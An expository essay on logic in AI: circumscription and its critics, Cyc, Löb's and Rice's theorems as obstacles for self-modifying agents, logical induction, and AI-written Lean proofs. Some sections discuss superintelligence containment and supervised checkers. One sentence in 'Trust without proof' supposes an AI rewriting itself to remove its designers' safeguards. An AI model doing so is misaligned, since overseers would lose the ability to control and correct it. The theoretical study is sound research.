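Suppose the program has only this rule and the fact that Tweety is a bird. Ordinary logic can't prove that Tweety flies, because he might be abnormal. Of the possibilities consistent with the rule and the fact, circumscription keeps only those with as few abnormal things as possible. More exactly, it discards a possibility if another one makes only some of the same things abnormal. Here nothing has to be abnormal, so it follows that Tweety is normal and flies.

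Then the program is told that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. If Tweety were normal, the rule would imply that he flies, which is now known to be false. He must therefore be abnormal, and the program no longer concludes that he flies. The rule about birds didn't have to mention penguins. In a similar example of McCarthy's, a program assumes that nothing prevents a boat from crossing the river, and gives up the assumption if it is told of a leak or of a fence down the middle of the river.

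Conclusions reached by circumscription are less certain than deductions. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy called them conjectures that the program knows all the relevant facts. They are also harder to check. To check a line of an ordinary proof, a program needs only the rule and the earlier lines it cites. To check that Tweety may count as normal, it has to establish that nothing in the knowledge base makes him abnormal. No mechanical procedure can always do this in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

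Worse, the method can pick out possibilities that its users never intended. In 1985 McCarthy agreed with Drew McDermott, a logician of AI at Yale, that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem. The idea was to assume that facts persist, and to count every change as an abnormality. McDermott and Steve Hanks then found a case in which this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. People conclude that Fred dies, but the logic allows two stories:

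| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded |
| After waiting | Fred is alive, the gun is loaded | Fred is alive, the gun is not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| What failed to persist | Fred's life, at the shot | The gun's being loaded, during the wait |

Each story contains an abnormality that the other lacks, so circumscription keeps both and can't conclude that Fred dies. Vladimir Lifschitz, a colleague of McCarthy's, repaired the example with axioms that rule out changes without a cause. McCarthy expected even these to need further work. Researchers could fix each such failure, but someone first had to notice it, and this one took only a handful of axioms to produce.

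### McDermott's objection

McDermott had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, so it made an impression when he turned against the programme in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987). He reconstructed the case for it roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. The programs must represent this knowledge somehow.
3. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs.
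4. They need a notation with an exact account of what makes each sentence true, and only logic has one.
5. A significant part of the reasoning we want from the programs is deduction.

What follows deductively from the axioms hardly matters unless the last claim is true, and McDermott had come to think it was false. "Unfortunately, very few interesting inferences are deductions," he wrote. Someone who finds an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is looking for a good explanation, and no explanation follows deductively from the cup's existence. McDermott considered six defences of the programme and found them all inadequate. One was to add a metatheory, a second set of axioms about which inferences to draw from the first. He thought nothing general could be said about such theories, and that anyone who let them do whatever was needed might as well admit to doing ordinary programming.

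McCarthy conceded in his notes that reasoning about the soda cup called for something besides deduction, but held that deduction was also essential. He thought McDermott was wrong to say that people don't prove that their plans will work, because they do something very like it within a model of the situation. A traveller whose train arrives at 10:40 can deduce from the timetable that she will catch the 10:50. McCarthy agreed that it takes more than deduction to answer questions such as whether to trust the timetable.

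*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned draft in McCarthy's files, answers that McDermott had asked the wrong question. It argues that what matters is whether a machine could usefully carry out an inference as a deduction, even if people make it some other way. For example, someone who has never studied geometry may see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles by picturing it, but since Euclid we have also been able to deduce it. This is a good reply to the claim that deduction has no place in such reasoning. But the draft also admits that bringing a new part of the world within reach of deduction has always taken many years of slow work, which is a problem because everyday life has a great many such parts.

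Doyle, who had developed one of the nonmonotonic logics with McDermott, agreed with most of the critique but not with its pessimism. He thought that reasoning is something an agent does, and that the logicists had mistaken it for part of the agent's structure. On this view, we should ask whether each step is rational given what the agent wants, and rational steps are usually not deductions. The rule about birds then expresses a preference for assuming that a bird flies. Doyle compared such assumptions to Pascal's wager, in which a person adopts a belief because of what she stands to gain. A program can follow these preferences without searching all its knowledge for contradictions, which is far easier than computing the conclusions of nonmonotonic logic. McDermott feared that nothing remained except to start programming, and Doyle's answer was to specify agents formally before building them.

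David Israel was less impressed by McDermott's critique. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist who becomes more anti-Communist than any conservative, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison fully. He wanted to settle first what logicism was. In a later essay on logic's roles in AI, Israel valued logic mainly for its analytical tools, and someone who shares that view can accept much of McDermott's case without giving up on logic.

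Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought McDermott had been too kind to logic, and likened him to a child who has found out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes somebody will prove him wrong. They objected to writing the knowledge down first, because in their experience builders of expert systems discovered what was missing only by running a program and watching it make mistakes. They also doubted that facts from different fields would work together just because they were in the same language. To find out whether a paper clip can serve as a key ring, a program might do better with a three-dimensional model of the clip than with axioms about wires and holes. Deduction can show that a step is sound, but not which of the many sound steps is worth taking. Bobrow and Stefik therefore wanted to use other methods to find a conclusion, and logic to show people how it follows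 from its assumptions.

### Contradictions and purposes

McDermott objected that deduction leaves too much out. With a large store of everyday knowledge, deduction can also prove too much, because a single contradiction lets it prove everything. Suppose a program stores both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open". From the first statement it can deduce "the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese". Combining that with the second statement, it can deduce that the moon is made of cheese.

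Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, gave the example of experts on the safety of a nuclear plant. They use many small theories, each consistent in itself, but some imply that the plant is safe and others imply that it isn't. Logic helps the experts work out what each theory implies, but they have to debate and negotiate to choose between the theories. Hewitt still admired deduction because it lets different people check the same proof at different times and places.

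Nilsson's 1987 draft, which became the standard defence of the programme, took a more flexible position than critics attributed to logicists. Nilsson called deduction an important part of reasoning but not all of it. He expected efficient programs to compute most answers directly from lists and tables, with deduction as a fallback. To deal with contradictions, he proposed that a machine could keep several theories and use a metatheory to choose among them, as physicists sometimes treat light as a wave and sometimes as particles. He still wanted nearly all of a machine's knowledge, including its knowledge of how to reason, to consist of sentences not tied to any particular use.

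Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, attacked that last hope. He argued that if different theories are useful in different circumstances, they are useful for different purposes, so people can't write knowledge down without regard to its use. His example was QA3, an early program by Cordell Green that planned by proving theorems. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whether QA3 found a solution depended on which of several logically equivalent wordings of the axioms Green used. Moore had made the same observation about other axioms and concluded that logicists should choose their wording carefully. But choosing a wording to suit the theorem prover means thinking about how the knowledge will be used, so on this point Moore's remedy supports Birnbaum.

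McCarthy had proposed a bolder way to handle contradictory theories. He would add "unless something is abnormal" to every belief, combine all the theories into one, and use circumscription to minimize the abnormalities. This removes the contradictions, but Birnbaum thought nobody would then know what the combined theory implied. Researchers had failed to predict what circumscription would do with a few sentences about Fred and a gun, so they were unlikely to predict its effect on a million sentences.

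Birnbaum suggested replacing the logicists' theory of meaning with one in which a representation gets its meaning from the part it plays in thought, perception and action. He admitted that this wouldn't satisfy the logicists, because it gives no way to specify what a machine knows independently of what it does. He also gave them credit for insisting that what a machine knows matters more than how its program runs. His strongest point was that a machine that learns from many sources will have to cope with contradictory beliefs. People do this all the time without inferring from a contradiction that every statement is true, as classical logic allows.

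### Cyc and the learned models

While the logicists and their critics argued, Douglas Lenat tried to write the axioms down. He began the Cyc project in Texas in 1984 to give a computer the knowledge that books leave out because every reader already has it, such as the fact that dead people don't go shopping. His team entered this knowledge by hand in a formal language. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of it, the system could learn the rest by reading.

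By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. Its builders had made concessions to the critics by dividing the knowledge into "microtheories", which may contradict one another, and by adding hundreds of specialised reasoning programs because general theorem proving was too slow. Companies and government agencies paid to use Cyc for particular tasks. But it never came to learn mainly by reading, and its owner, Cycorp, published too few systematic tests for outsiders to judge how much common sense it had.

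Elsewhere, researchers narrowed the programme to manageable pieces. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) reports that work on knowledge representation has mostly absorbed McCarthy's project of formalizing common sense. *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, by Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, took on a small part of what Hayes had planned, with a preliminary set of axioms about containers and their contents. People can infer a lot about containers from very little information. For example, we know that a pen in a closed box will go where the box goes, without knowing the shape of either.

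Language models reached much of McCarthy's goal by a different route. They learn from enormous amounts of text instead of axioms written by people. If you tell one that you have a rowing boat, it will suggest rowing across the river, and if you add that there is a fence down the middle, it will suggest something else. It has learned the exceptions along with the rules, so nobody has to list them. People can improve its behaviour by telling it things, as McCarthy wanted for the advice taker, and they can do so in plain English. In 1987 Nilsson considered English as a language for machine knowledge, since every book would then be available to computers at once, but he rejected it as too ambiguous, which was a reasonable judgement at the time but turned out to be wrong.

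McCarthy told McDermott that the only way to beat the logicists was to find a much better method that wasn't "just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a new formalism for general common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. The learned models are certainly a much better method, but whether they are logic in disguise depends on what we count as logic. When a model works through a problem in English, it uses "not", "or", "every" and "some", so it can express everything Moore thought essential, and it can solve his puzzle about the blocks. If that is enough to make a system a logic, McCarthy wins at least part of his bet. But no fixed set of inference rules governs what the model writes, so its conclusions may not follow from its premises, and logic was attractive because it guaranteed that they would.

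The success of these models refutes the claim that a machine must think in formal logic to have common sense. Cyc's history is weaker evidence, since a project can fail for lack of money or good management, but it shows how expensive the logical approach was. Neither is evidence against using logic for problems that somebody has already stated exactly, where the logicists' main difficulties largely disappear. The axioms of arithmetic have no unlisted exceptions, and a proof doesn't need an assumption that a prime number stays prime from one step to the next. A model can pass such a problem to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, or write a proof for a proof assistant to check.

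OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an example of the second arrangement, which is close to what Bobrow and Stefik recommended. For an everyday question, a person or program must first translate the situation into formulas, and can leave out the potato in the exhaust pipe.

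## Agents that reason about themselves, and the limits set by Löb and Rice

A computer program is already written in an exact language, so anyone who wants to prove things about it doesn't have to translate it into one and risk leaving something out. This makes an AI system's own code a promising subject for proof. A system that can rewrite itself, or build a more capable successor, could first prove that the new version will behave safely. MIRI studied such systems in theory, without expecting anyone to build an AI out of logic. In 2013 two of its researchers showed that Löb's theorem, from the 1950s, blocks the simplest design. Critics replied that the theorem has little to do with the AI systems people are likely to build.

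### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with mechanically recognisable axioms, strong enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers. Proofs are strings of symbols, and we can encode strings as numbers, so T can express claims about its own proofs. For every sentence P there is a sentence of arithmetic, written □P, that means "T proves P". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

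The sentence □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it can prove P itself. A consistent system leaves some sentences unproved, so T, if consistent, can't prove □P → P for every P, even though anyone who trusts T believes all of these sentences.

If P is the false equation 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

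The proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to build a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P". The theorem's hypothesis is that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence □L → P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check the proof of L.
3. So if T proves L, it proves P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
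4. Together with the assumption □P → P, this means that T proves □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By step 2, T then proves □L, and by step 4 it proves P.

### An agent that cannot trust its copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for AI in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents, named for the way a tile repeats across a floor. *Seeking collaborators*, a later call for research help, describes the problem as analysing when one agent will choose to modify another, usually its own future self. A property tiles if agents that have it will preserve it when they make these modifications.

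Suppose a program called A runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers handing control to B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but runs on a faster computer. A could try to approve B as follows:

1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So B will take only safe actions.

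A can establish the first line by reading B's code. The second line is □P → P, where P is "this action is safe", and A needs it for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only for actions that T already proves safe. A could check all of B's future actions one at a time, but there would be little point in building B if A could foresee them all. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do.

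A's designers trust T, so they accept the second line, and that is why they thought A was safe, but A can't use this argument itself.

The problem arises even when B is no faster than A, such as when B is an exact copy of A or is A itself tomorrow. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student who worked with MIRI, gave the example of someone offering an agent $10 to destroy itself. If the agent can't conclude that its later decisions will be good, it has no clear reason to refuse.

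### Ways round the obstacle

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system T can't prove every sentence of the form "if T proves P, then P", but a stronger system can prove all of these sentences about T. Adding every such sentence about T₀ to T₀ gives T₁, which can be extended in the same way to T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. The hundredth successor uses T₀ and can't approve a successor like itself. People who discussed the draft compared this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

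Starting with a higher-numbered system allows more generations of successors, but still only a finite number. We could combine all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one that can prove each of them reliable, but an agent using it would still have to give its successor a particular one, such as T₅₀₀₀, and each later successor would need a lower-numbered system. Each successor also has to use a weaker logic than its maker, which is odd when the purpose of building it was to have something more capable.

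Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, found a way for every successor to use the same system. The system contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number, and an agent may act only after proving that the action won't lead to disaster within κ steps. If the system proves a statement about κ, and κ is above zero, it may conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1. This weaker form of self-trust doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, and it is enough for A because B starts one step later, so A only needs B's actions to be safe for the remaining κ − 1 steps. κ can be any whole number, but no agent in the series ever proves that disaster will never happen.

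Too much trust causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed, and may leave the job to its successor once it has proved that the successor will ensure this. If every agent in an endless series can prove this about its successor, each leaves the job to the next and nobody presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

Löb's theorem can also help agents to trust each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate". Both will cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. To see why, let P be "both cooperate". If T proves P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. A version of the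 theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result for programs with limited time, if the limit is high enough. Earlier schemes had each program check that the other's code was identical to its own, which fails if the two differ by a single character.

### Whether the obstacle matters

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post announcing the draft, Yudkowsky conceded that a realistic AI would work very differently from the agents in the paper. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give the description is confused about chess. He hoped that an exact account of an unrealistic agent would at least let people say exactly what was missing from it.

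A commenter named Jonah objected that there were so many possible designs for an advanced AI that work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. He suggested that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, which also improves itself and keeps roughly to the goal of growth. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a proof that one economy could build another while preserving its basic prices, because it would give a new angle on the same problem. His reply is a fair defence of the paper as a first step in theory, but it doesn't show that builders of AI will ever meet the obstacle.

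The most detailed argument followed Luke Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, published later in 2013. Jacob Steinhardt commented that MIRI hadn't thought concretely enough about Löb's theorem. He said that people predict their own behaviour well enough without being hindered by the theorem, and that he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. He also pointed out that researchers routinely prove facts about programs, even though Rice's theorem shows that the general problem is unsolvable.

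Christiano answered that nobody yet had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People clearly do reason this way, but that only shows there is something left to understand. In the discussion of the tiling draft, he had compared the objection to telling the first logicians not to bother formalizing deduction because people already reasoned quite well. He agreed that real agents probably wouldn't use logic as naively as A does. He thought replacing proofs with probabilities weakened the argument that self-trust was impossible, but in 2013 nobody had shown that it was possible either.

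Christiano's reply supports studying the obstacle as a theoretical problem. Fallenstein made the stronger claim that a safe self-modifying AI would probably need something very like formal proof. He asked Steinhardt to imagine a simulation of his (Steinhardt's) brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that the simulation would either end up with very different values or realise that ordinary judgement was too unreliable for most of the changes. Steinhardt thought that some form of reasoning closer to human judgement than to formal logic would probably be safe enough, and that Löb's theorem wouldn't apply to it. The two agreed that this was their main disagreement.

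### What Rice's theorem rules out

Steinhardt's other example is based on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program outputs 7. Take any program M, and write a new one that runs M, ignores M's output, and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when M stops. The checker could therefore determine whether M stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same argument works if we replace "outputs 7" with "causes an explosion".

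Rice's theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong. A checker can lack one of these features and still be useful. Steinhardt explained that a program analyser may prove that a program meets its specification, give a counterexample, or reach no verdict. If the analyser reaches no verdict on one change to an AI's code, the AI can try a different change. Another commenter called Rice's theorem "the biggest, nastiest rock we semantics folks have to crawl around". The usual way around it is to design programming languages that exclude the difficult programs. In some languages, for example, every program is certain to stop.

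Steinhardt described a method that groups a program's possible states into a few classes. Suppose a controller fills a 100-litre water tank. It opens the tap only when the tank contains less than 70 litres, and the tap adds at most 20 litres per step. From any level below 70, one step takes the tank to less than 90. From any level between 70 and 100, the tap stays shut and the level can't rise. These two classes cover infinitely many water levels and show that the tank never overflows. If the tap could add 40 litres, the method would show that the tank might overflow, because a tank with 69 litres could then reach 109.

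People have nevertheless used such theorems to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, since containing it would require deciding whether an arbitrary program is harmful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that the problems we want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. The response is right about what the theorems imply, but it is harder to say whether anyone can write a highly capable AI in a form that permits useful proofs.

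Fallenstein accepted the point about Rice's theorem but replied that undecidability had never been the issue. Steinhardt had suggested that an AI should change its code only with a proof that the change is safe, and A already follows that rule. Steinhardt trusted the rule because he believed that whatever the checker proved would be true, but A can't prove this about B.

Fallenstein also doubted that step-by-step analysis would scale. The designers of the first AI in a long series can't analyse the millionth, because a much cleverer machine will have built it on principles they don't understand. They need a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors. The first AI needs the same argument, since it can't analyse the millionth AI either.

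### How sure each change has to be

The case for requiring proofs depends on how errors accumulate. In the post on tiling agents, Yudkowsky said he wanted proof in order to avoid a design in which every self-modification adds an independent chance of catastrophe, not for a feeling of absolute safety. If each change has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

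| Risk per change | Risk over 1,000 changes | Risk over a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.000001% | 1% |

To keep the total risk of a billion changes below 1%, each change must have less than about one chance in 100 billion of ending in disaster. Testing can hardly establish this, because even with perfectly representative tests, we would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident. The same difficulty would apply to a design one commenter preferred, in which an agent tries out its successors in simulation.

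Proofs are different because they share their assumptions. A 0.5% chance that an axiom or the definition of safety is wrong remains a single 0.5% risk, however many changes depend on it. The correctness of the proof checker is also a shared assumption, but a less reassuring one, because a system that submits a billion proofs has a billion chances to hit a bug like those Lean's developers fixed in July 2026.

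The arithmetic is correct, but its importance depends on the number of dangerous changes. Yudkowsky argued that people's example doesn't show that informal judgement is good enough, since people don't make billions of successive changes to themselves. Jonah asked why an AI would need to make that many. A system that makes 1,000 changes must keep the risk of each to about 1 in 100,000 for the total risk to stay below 1%, and one that can undo its mistakes can tolerate a higher risk per change. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with changes that could affect an AI's goals or how it interprets them. A commenter, V_V, gave the example of an AI that replaces one sorting routine with a faster one. The AI only has to prove that both put lists in the same order, which doesn't require trusting its own future proofs.

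A designer can also keep the checker out of the system's reach. Amin's interpreter works this way, since every change to its rules needs a Lean proof. Each proof covers only one change and doesn't have to cover what the changed program might approve later, because the same outside kernel will check that too. The people who run the interpreter can then argue that it remains safe after any number of changes, without the interpreter having to make this argument itself. The obstacle returns if the system may replace its checker, or if it has to evaluate successors that will run elsewhere with their own checkers. V_V suggested a similar arrangement in 2013, with a safety module that vetoes dangerous actions. But V_V also let the AI propose changes to the module, so somebody has to decide what the module may approve.

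### Probabilities for mathematical statements

A mathematician may think an unproved conjecture is 90% likely to be true. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this, because it assigns a probability of 1 to everything that follows from what a person knows, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth depends only on mathematics. An AI that could assign sensible probabilities to such statements might trust its successors highly without proving that they are right, and so avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem.

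In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can assign probabilities to all the sentences of its language and also have nearly complete information about those probabilities. If the probability P(φ) of a sentence φ lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Such self-knowledge usually leads to paradox. Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.5", where P(G) is the probability the system assigns to G. If P(G) were 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) is less than 0.4", and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would assign probability 1 to "P(G) is greater than 0.6", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Only 0.5 avoids a contradiction. The system then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501,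 or within any narrower range around 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

Muehlhauser had given the late discovery of this result as an example of inefficient research. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold the result, and Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its importance. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't supply a program to compute them.

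Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to logical sentences. It works like a betting market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Every day a theorem prover announces more theorems and the algorithm sets new prices. No trader whose strategy can be computed efficiently should be able to make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. The algorithm simulates more and more traders and picks prices at which they gain almost nothing as a group.

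This condition implies much of what we would want from such probabilities. Suppose the market sells shares in statements such as "this digit is 7" about digits of π that are too far along to compute in time. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could make money by always selling, because only about one digit in ten is a 7. The price therefore approaches 10 cents, unless some efficient program can find a pattern in the digits. Theorems also get high prices before anyone proves them, if a trader could have recognised the pattern they belong to.

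The algorithm also comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly speaking, if it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 70%, it gives the sentence at least 70% now. It also becomes confident that T has no short proof of a contradiction, where the limit on length can be any computable function of the date. Neither belief needs a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them.

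But the guarantees hold only in the long run. They don't cover how good the price of a particular sentence will be on a particular day, so they don't help someone who wants less than one chance in 100 billion of a disaster at the next change. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it provides beliefs without a theory of how to act on them. Proofs could give the confidence that Fallenstein wanted, but an agent can't fully trust its successors' proofs. Logical induction allows that trust but doesn't give the same confidence.

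### The reviews of 2016

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts reviewed this research anonymously. Soares published a reply along with his earlier predictions about the reviews, and called the reviews a very valuable record of what experts thought. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other work it could support. It still gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it granted another $3.75 million, partly because a machine learning researcher it respected had written a very positive review of logical induction.

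These judgements are compatible with Soares's defence of the work. He wanted a theory of how a capable reasoner should handle questions it can't yet answer, and logical induction is a real advance towards one. The reviewers also asked whether such a theory would make AI safer, and there was much less evidence of that.

### Trust without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities still faces the question of when it can trust its successors. An AI with no good reason to trust its future self may have a motive to rewrite itself, and could remove the safeguards its designers built in. A theory of when an agent can trust its successors might also help people decide when they can justifiably trust an AI.

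In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) address the problem for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong hadn't shown that any such agent would keep its decision rule. Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations, even if a different action looks better afterwards.

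They chose it because of cases like this one. A reliable predictor is about to toss a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor will give the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100, so an ordinary maximiser of expected utility would refuse. Since it can foresee this, it would rewrite itself before the toss into an agent that pays. Its decision rule therefore doesn't tile, even though the rule involves no proofs. An updateless agent would already pay after tails, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

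An AI may face a predictor like this if other agents can read its code, because they can work out what it would do and treat it accordingly.

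## Computer-checked proof in AI mathematics

AI systems now write formal proofs in mathematics, some of them millions of lines long, although nobody has built an agent that approves its successors by proof. Mathematics suits formal proof better than any other subject because its premises are exact and don't come from observation, so it is where we would most expect AI systems to think in logic. But the most successful systems do most of their thinking in ordinary mathematical language, and people use logic mainly to check the results.

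### Searching in Lean or reasoning in prose

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, comes close to reasoning in a formal language. It starts from a statement in Lean. At each position, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and a neural network proposes tactics and estimates how promising the position is. Lean runs a tactic and either rejects it or returns the goals that remain. AlphaProof explores a tree of positions, much as a chess program explores moves, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to finished proofs. Because Lean checks the proofs, the system could train on tens of millions of problems without anyone marking its answers.

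In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion program solved a fourth. Their combined score was high enough for a silver medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini and an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*). Both wrote their solutions in English, within the contestants' time limit and without a proof assistant. Prose has a further advantage in research. AlphaProof and similar systems mostly search for proofs of statements that somebody has already formalized (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Turing Agent*), but a research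 paper introduces its own definitions, which someone must first translate into formal language.

Mathematical papers by AI systems therefore tend to look like papers by people. Claude (2026), a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, lists Anthropic's language model as its author. It consists of about thirty pages of ordinary mathematics, with the formal verification in an appendix.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

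A large experiment by Anthropic suggests that writing a formal proof does not make a model think more formally. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected a formal version to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents working in parallel wrote one in 11 days. It proves about 29,500 intermediate theorems and has about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, Lean's main user-built library of formal mathematics.

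The first attempts failed after some early progress because the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. The agents could use the graph to choose what to prove next, and could search plain-language descriptions of the theorems for ones to reuse. Work from the failed attempts still makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents could follow a simplified version of Wiles's argument that other mathematicians had published.

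Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints passages from Claude's reasoning during the run, which are full of hunches, half-remembered references and corrections. On the eighth day, for example, Claude needed to count the essentially different objects of a certain kind. Its first answer, from memory, was one. But in a standard formula, each object contributes a fraction of the form 1/w, where w is a whole number, and the fractions add up to 5/12. Since 5/12 doesn't have that form, the answer couldn't be one. Claude then recalled a fact that implies there are two, which fits, since 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

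This is defeasible reasoning, though its purpose was to produce a formal proof. Claude chose most of the printed passages, so they may not be typical. But the agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false statements this way.

Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel, both accepted the finished proof, which assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparator program confirmed that the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

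Anthropic also says that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results. Claude appears to test its hypotheses with partial formal proofs, much as it would with numerical simulations. Lean can also influence which argument a system uses, even if most of the reasoning is in prose. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that needs a number C at least as large as two nonnegative numbers, A and B. A person would naturally choose the larger of the two, but their system, Turing Agent, might choose A + B + 1 because Lean's automation for linear arithmetic can then handle the inequalities that follow.

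### How the results of 2026 came about

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. As Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, mathematicians had already proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis using polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, such as (x − 2)⁵, which has a zero of multiplicity five at x = 2. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the whole numbers. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate it with a long chain of constructions from another part of number theory.

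Lean can confirm that such an analogy works, but its rules don't provide a way to find one. Alpöge chose not to publish an English version of the proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code.

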